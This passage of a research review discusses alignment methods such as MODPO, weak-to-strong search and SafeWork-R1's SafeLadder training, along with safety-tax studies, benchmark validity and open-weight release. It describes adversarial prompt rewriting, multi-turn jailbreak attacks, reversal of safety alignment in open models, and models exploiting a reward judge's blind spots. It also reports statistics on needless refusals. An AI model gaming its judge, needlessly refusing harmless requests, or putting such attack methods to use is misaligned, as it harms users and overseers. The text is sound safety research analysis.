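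Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, independently studied when MODPO has to trade one objective off against another. With human-annotated data, helpfulness improved together with correctness, and also with coherence, at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted. The researchers could predict these outcomes before training by measuring how often the two goals favoured different answers, and whether the starting model's better answers on one goal were also better on the other.

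The same predictions failed on data annotated by GPT-4. Truthfulness, for instance, appeared to fall at every weight even though it had seemed compatible with helpfulness. This was partly because the trained models gave answers of up to about 970 words, full of repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, scores on both goals rose. Some apparent conflicts between values may therefore come from faults in the text or the scoring, which matters for the laboratory's later idea of "co-evolution", training meant to raise safety and capability together. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), which uses MODPO as a baseline, investigates another possible cause, that the prompts in the training data limit how far both goals can rise.

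MODPO trains a separate model for every weighting, which now looks dated. Tsoi and Dönmez tried using the nearest trained model or blending two neighbours, but neither reliably matched a model trained at the desired weight. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model that takes the weights in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversarial algorithm keeps shifting the mix of weightings toward those the model handles worst. On most tasks, including BeaverTails, this gave the best trade-off front of the methods compared. Training took about nine GPU hours, a tenth of the compute needed to train a model for each weighting.

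### Weak-to-strong search

Both DPO and MODPO change a model's weights, which takes a lot of computation for a large model and is impossible for outsiders if the developer keeps the weights private. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the large model's weights unchanged and uses two small models to steer it. Yang is fifth of the six authors. Zhanhui Zhou proposed the idea, wrote the code and ran most of the initial experiments. Zhixuan Liu helped with further tests, and the paper credits Yang and the others with feedback.

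The method reuses the identity behind DPO. It compares a small model tuned on human preferences with its untuned version, and uses the tuned model's log-probability for a text minus the untuned model's as a reward. Because log-probabilities add up fragment by fragment, this reward can also score unfinished answers, while an ordinary reward model scores only finished ones.

The large model writes the answer in chunks. Suppose the search has kept two possible beginnings, P and Q. The large model writes two continuations of each, which makes four candidates. Both small models then compute the log-probability of every candidate from its first word, and the search subtracts the untuned figure from the tuned one. With invented numbers, the round might go like this:

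| Candidate | Tuned small model | Untuned small model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, first continuation | −36 | −39 | 3 | Kept |
| P, second continuation | −41 | −43 | 2 | Kept |
| Q, first continuation | −33 | −34 | 1 | Dropped |
| Q, second continuation | −40 | −39 | −1 | Dropped |

Both remaining continuations come from P, so the search has discarded Q. The tuned model gave Q's first continuation the highest probability, but the search discards it because the score measures how much tuning raised the probability. The large model then extends the two remaining texts, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. The search returns the answer with the highest score.

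The small models only rank text, so they don't need the large model's vocabulary or access to its internals. The method can therefore steer a model that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface.

In early tests the guides were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. On summarisation they brought much larger models close to the results of direct fine-tuning. A harder test, AlpacaEval 2.0, compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which also judged the answers, and the results were corrected for answer length. Guidance from a pair of models with 7 billion parameters raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. On their own, the small models won only about 10% of the time. A weak model can apparently help a stronger one because choosing between two passages is easier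 than writing them.

The gains are modest and require extra computation. In the GPT-2 tests, the search repeatedly generated 16 continuations of five fragments each and discarded 12. Keeping more candidates or using shorter chunks gives the guides more influence but requires more computation. It also increases the risk of over-optimization, where the search finds text that scores well without being better.

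The guidance can't be better than the small models' preferences. If tuning made them favour flattery, the search will pick the most flattering text the large model generates. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, summarisation and general instructions, so their results don't show that a small model can steer a large one away from dangerous answers. The models they steered are also long out of date.

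### Yang's alignment papers of 2025

Weak-to-strong search can score a response only after some of it has been written. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, on which Yang is a corresponding author, suggests that some features of a response can be predicted earlier. Dong, Zhou and their co-authors recorded models' internal activity after they had read a prompt but before they wrote anything. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict features of the coming answer from this activity. The probes did clearly better than chance at predicting the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, the final choice on a multiple-choice question and whether that choice would be correct. They also worked, though less accurately, on datasets they had not been trained on. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse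 than the probes.

A developer might use such a probe to stop a probable mistake before the user sees it. It is less clear whether the result shows planning, because a hard mathematics question usually needs more steps, and a probe could succeed by detecting the question's difficulty rather than a plan for the answer. The paper leaves open whether the information the probes detect influences what the model writes. Testing this would require changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes to match.

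*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), on which Yang is one of two corresponding authors, presents a method that trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other. The attacker rewrites a prompt in eight ways, and the training program measures how much each rewrite raises the defender's probability of giving a known harmful answer over a known safe one. This measurement replaces an outside judge, whose mistakes the models might learn to exploit. DPO then trains the attacker to prefer its most effective rewrite to its least effective one, and trains the defender to prefer the safe answer even when given the most effective rewrite. The cycle repeats with the updated models.

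The researchers applied this to two open-weight models. Mistral-7B began with weak safeguards, while Llama-3-8B was already cautious.

| Measure | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that succeed | 56.25% | 11.25% | 7.50% | 6.25% |
| Attacks with an optimised string of text that succeed | 67.50% | 41.25% | 16.25% | 13.75% |
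| Harmful outputs on ordinary test prompts | 5.88% | 0.43% | 1.95% | 1.34% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20.00% | 40.89% | 44.00% | 45.56% |
| MT-Bench, a test of general ability | 6.78 | 6.59 | 7.53 | 7.59 |

Mistral became much safer by most measures, though the optimised attacks still worked about four times in ten. It also refused twice as many harmless requests, a problem Yang's survey had identified a year earlier. The abstract describes the model's usefulness as "competitive" based on MT-Bench and a comparison with the original model, neither of which is designed to detect false refusals. Ordinary DPO also raised false refusals, to 29.33%, so the attacker isn't the only cause.

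Llama gained less on almost every measure, probably because there was less to fix. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the rise in false refusals and suggest building usefulness into the training objective. The laboratory's 2026 system, ReSI, partly does this with its check on harmless questions.

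## SafeWork-R1: can safety and capability rise together, and does the safety last?

Adversarial training made Mistral-7B safer but doubled its needless refusals. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory reported a much larger attempt to avoid this kind of tradeoff. *SafeWork-R1* describes a model of the same name that accepts images and text and reasons in writing before it answers. The developers started from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and trained it further using a procedure called SafeLadder. They say the result puts the AI-45° Law into practice, with safety and capability "co-evolving". Yang led one of the project's sub-teams, but the credits don't show which part of the work it did.

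### Three verifiers

A verifier is a model or rule that scores outputs during training to provide the reward. SafeLadder uses simple rules where possible, such as for checking answers to math problems, and three trained models for everything else.

The safety verifier is a small model that reads English and Chinese. People sorted its training answers into six classes, including "unsafe", "safe with warning" and "unnecessary refusal", so it can penalize needless refusals as well as harmful answers. On the laboratory's own test set, it judged 86% of answers correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1, the best of the other models.

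The value verifier classifies answers to moral conflicts as good or bad. Its 80,000 training examples cover more than 70 kinds of situation, which the laboratory developed with experts from the humanities and social sciences. The verifier's score is the probability it assigns to the word "good".

The knowledge verifier is meant to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. If training rewards only the final answer, a model that guesses on questions with four options is rewarded a quarter of the time, whatever its reasoning. The developers therefore asked models the same question repeatedly. They counted a correct answer as a good example if the model gave it consistently, and as a bad example, like the wrong answers, if it did not.

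### Four stages of training

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of them written by more capable models. For mathematics and code, the developers keep only the examples that reach the right answer.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on several goals at once. The reward is a weighted sum,

w₁R(visual focus) + w₂R(helpfulness) + w₃R(format) + w₄R(task),

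where the task term covers safety, values, factual accuracy and following instructions. The model first trains on general capability alone and then on safety, values and capability together. The developers chose this order because models tended to forget safety training when they went on to harder material. They also expected a more capable model to understand risky requests better.

The third stage shortens the reasoning. Reasoning models often write out harmful details in their reasoning and then refuse in the final answer, so shorter reasoning gives them fewer chances to do harm. On general questions, the training program sorts a batch of answers by length. A long answer with a reward of 1 loses 0.025 from its training signal, and each short answer gains 0.025 times the average reward of the long ones. These adjustments are so small that length matters mainly between answers that are otherwise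 about equally good, but a version trained this way did better on safety and value tests than one trained without it.

In the last stage the model learns to search the web and to state how confident it is. Training maximises accuracy while trying to keep a reliability score U, which reflects whether confidence matches correctness, above 0.9. The weight λ on reliability changes after each step:

λ ← λ · exp[β(0.9 − U)].

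λ grows when U is below 0.9, which gives reliability more weight, and shrinks when U is above 0.9. On four search tests, average accuracy rose from 26% for the base model to 43%, and the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 43% to 8%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but was confidently wrong 46% of the time. This is the project's clearest case of a capability and a kind of safety improving together, and the method used adjusts the balance between them as it runs.

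### What improved and what got worse

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful requests with images) | 70.4% | 92.0% |
| MSSBench (requests that are safe or unsafe depending on the picture) | 53.8% | 74.8% |
| SIUO (harmless text and image that are dangerous together) | 38.2% | 90.5% |
| XSTest-Safe (harmless requests that the model answers) | 91.2% | 99.2% |
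| Average of these four | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| Average of five general tests | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.3% | 74.9% |

The laboratory reports an average improvement of 46.54% on safety benchmarks. This must be a relative gain, since the average in the table rose by 25.8 percentage points. Relative gains give a lot of weight to tests on which the base model did badly, such as SIUO. One of the benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, is partly Yang's own work.

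Half of the 7.7-point gain on general tests comes from a set of olympiad problems, where the score rose from 40.4% to 59.9%. Without that set, the gain is 4.8 points. The developers call the 7.7-point gain substantial but don't consider the 11.4-point fall on IFEval a significant drop. The failure rate on IFEval rose from 13.7% to 25.1%, which users would probably notice.

The averages also fit the law less well than the slogan suggests. The base model was close to the 45° line, with 61.2 for capability and 63.4 for safety, but SafeWork-R1's safety average ended about 20 points above its capability average. Zhou had warned against letting safety stay ahead of capability. Still, the laboratory is right not to conclude that its model is too safe, because the tests have no common scale. They can show only that both averages went up.

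The developers also attacked the model in long conversations meant to wear down its refusals. It gave harmless responses 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the base model and 81% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the laboratory's own safety verifier judged the responses. The same kind of judge had supplied rewards during training, and a model trained to satisfy a judge can learn its blind spots. When the developers read some of the conversations, they found occasional harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful. The 90% may therefore be too high, and an outside judge would provide a better test.

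The claim that SafeWork-R1 never deceives comes from a study with 243 participants. It is based on an analysis of the language in the conversations, which is a weak way to detect lies.

SafeLadder also worked on three other base models. In a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, harmful responses on the StrongReject test fell from 62.0% to 0.2%. Coding scores rose from 41.9% to 50.5%, while scores for graduate-level science and one mathematics test fell by about a point. The results for these three models omit instruction following, the ability that declined most in the main model.

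### Does a joint gain mean there is no trade-off?

Four models from one laboratory show that safety and capability scores can rise together, which is useful evidence that gains in safety don't always have to reduce capability. These results can't establish how the whole field develops, but the AI-45° Law is a recommendation and mainly depends on joint progress being possible.

A trade-off between safety and capability can remain even when both improve. Suppose the best models a developer can train today score (70, 60), (65, 70) or (60, 80), with capability first. Choosing among them means giving up some of one for more of the other, and MODPO's weights control that choice. Better data or methods might change the options to (80, 70), (75, 80) and (70, 90). A developer who moves from (65, 70) to (75, 80) gains on both because the whole Pareto front has moved outward, but choosing among the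 new options still means trading one for the other.

To find out what safety cost SafeWork-R1, the laboratory would need to train the same base model on the same general material without the safety material. Its main comparison is with the base model, which had neither. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, separated the two steps for a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
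|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning training, then refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning training, then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The third version scored more than 15 points higher in reasoning than the base model, but 7 points lower than the version that had only reasoning training. Short refusals improved safety far more but lowered reasoning by 31 points. Huang and colleagues call this loss the "safety tax". They limit their conclusion to training that adds safety after reasoning, and SafeWork-R1's developers cite their study as an example of the view they are answering. Training on both together may well reduce the tax, but SafeWork-R1's main results don't measure how much of it remains.

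Other researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax. In the study by Huang and colleagues, training a DeepSeek model on refusals written by a related DeepSeek model lowered its score on a science test by only 1 point, perhaps because the refusals resembled what it would have written itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by having each model generate its own safety examples, and reports better trade-offs on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance, consistent with SafeLadder's third stage.

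The most direct attempt is by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. At each step, their program calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two pull in opposite directions, the program replaces the safety change with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the new safety change is (0, 2), which removes only the part that would have damaged reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and found better safety and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of general reasoning.

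This supports co-evolution more strongly than SafeWork-R1 does, because the method compares each step with what reasoning training alone would have done. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps. The two goals still conflict, since otherwise the method would have nothing to remove. When they conflict badly, the correction removes much of the safety change, so the model may lose safety gains instead of reasoning ability. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing reasoning examples that conflict less with safety.

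### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The case for co-evolution also depends on the safety tests, because a score that mostly reflects capability will rise with capability even if nobody has made the model safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models followed that score. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For three kinds of jailbreak, attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training, the correlation was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack.

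SafeWork-R1's resistance to attack is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of its better reasoning. The moral tests are less convincing. On one, the model's scores for judging and classifying moral situations rose, but its score for responding to them fell from 75.7% to 70.9%.

Among the five models that the laboratory compared with SafeWork-R1, including the base model, the more capable ones tend to be safer. The rank correlation between average safety and average capability in its results is 0.6, but this means little with so few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that two tests appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The audit also found that a program that calls everything "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models on a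 third score.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety tests with the same label often ranked the models differently, so a high score on one "bias" or "refusal" test is weak evidence of a high score on another. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. SafeWork-R1 got better at handling harmful requests while still answering 99.2% of the harmless ones in XSTest-Safe, which is the best evidence that its safety gain is real.

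However, this gain is against familiar dangers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only risks defined in advance and 79% measured safety mainly by a pass rate. Pass rates don't account for how often a danger comes up. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, but because hateful requests were more common in real conversations, users' estimated exposure to harm from them was about six times as high as for self-harm.

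The four safety benchmarks for SafeWork-R1 also don't test for autonomous replication, power-seeking or deception, which are among the red lines in Yang's AI-45° paper. A model could score 100% on all four and still cross one of those red lines.

### Safety by design or standard training?

Zhou presents the SafeWork research as an example of making safe AI instead of making AI safe afterwards. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions this, noting that safety by design usually means new architectures or basic methods, chosen because people can interpret them or prove something about their behaviour. SafeWork-R1 uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much like other leading language models.

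The training order supports the essay. The laboratory started with another company's finished model, improved its general capability and only then introduced safety rewards. SafeLadder does mix safety with capability in the later training rather than adding a filter at the end, but "better integrated safety training" would describe it more accurately than "safety by design".

The developers also argue that safety has become part of how the model thinks. They measured how much information its internal activity carried about a safe reference answer, and found sudden peaks at words such as "remember" and "avoid", which they describe as signs of a "safety mindset". The peaks could also arise because such words are common in safe answers. A stronger test would suppress the activity at those points and check whether the model became less safe.

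### Safety after the weights are public

All the red-team tests of SafeWork-R1 attack it through its prompts, so they don't show what happens when someone changes its weights, which anyone can do once the weights are public.

A model can become less safe without being attacked. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training alone raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. SafeWork-R1's developers saw the same tendency to forget and designed their training to account for it, but they cannot control how later users train the model.

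Some of SafeWork-R1's protection comes from an optional system outside its weights, which someone who downloads the model can leave out. The laboratory, citing weak-to-strong search, uses separate models to score possible continuations while SafeWork-R1 writes. On 1,000 of the laboratory's own safety prompts, the system raised the score from 77.1 to 93.8.

Deliberate misuse is more worrying. In February 2024, Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues, including Yang as a corresponding author, reported in *Emulated Disalignment* that attackers can reverse the safety alignment of openly released models, so stronger alignment may increase the potential for harm. They called for developers to reconsider open release even for safety-trained models.

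This complicates the AI-45° Law, which treats higher safety as compensation for higher capability. A safety score measures the model as the developer released it. If others can reverse the alignment, a regulator can learn little from even an excellent score about how the model will behave when malicious users control it. For an open-weight model, the vertical axis of Yang's graph should show how much safety remains after determined attempts to remove it.

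There is still a good case for open weights, and much of the research in this section depends on them. Shanghai AI Laboratory could build SafeWork-R1 because Alibaba had published Qwen, and Huang and colleagues, at an American university, could measure the safety tax because they could retrain other people's models. Access through a company's interface is a poor substitute because, as Wang and colleagues note, they can't fully control which version of a model such a service runs, so nobody can be sure of repeating their tests exactly. Open weights also let hospitals or small companies run a model without sending their data elsewhere.

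A developer can also argue that holding back one model achieves little when similar ones are already public. This is reasonable for a model that is less capable than the best open ones, but much weaker for a model that would give the public a dangerous new ability. Each developer who releases a model on these grounds strengthens the argument for the next developer by adding to the models already public.

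Shanghai AI Laboratory has continued to publish models since the 2024 paper, and the SafeWork-R1 report promises an open release related to the training software. This may be consistent with the paper, which called for a reassessment rather than a ban. But the laboratory's case for SafeWork-R1 rests on tests of the unmodified model, and those tests can't address the paper's objection.

In 2026 much of the technical debate was about the conditions for releasing model weights. The data filtering that Casper and Mindermann favour would keep some dangerous knowledge out of the model, whereas SafeLadder teaches a finished model to handle requests for it. This difference, together with the stricter warning thresholds that Tse and colleagues want for open-weight models, suggests that developers should test a model after trying to remove its safeguards, and publish the weights only if the result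 would still be acceptable. This rule would be little burden for a weak model, but it could mean keeping a strong model's weights private, however well the aligned version scores.
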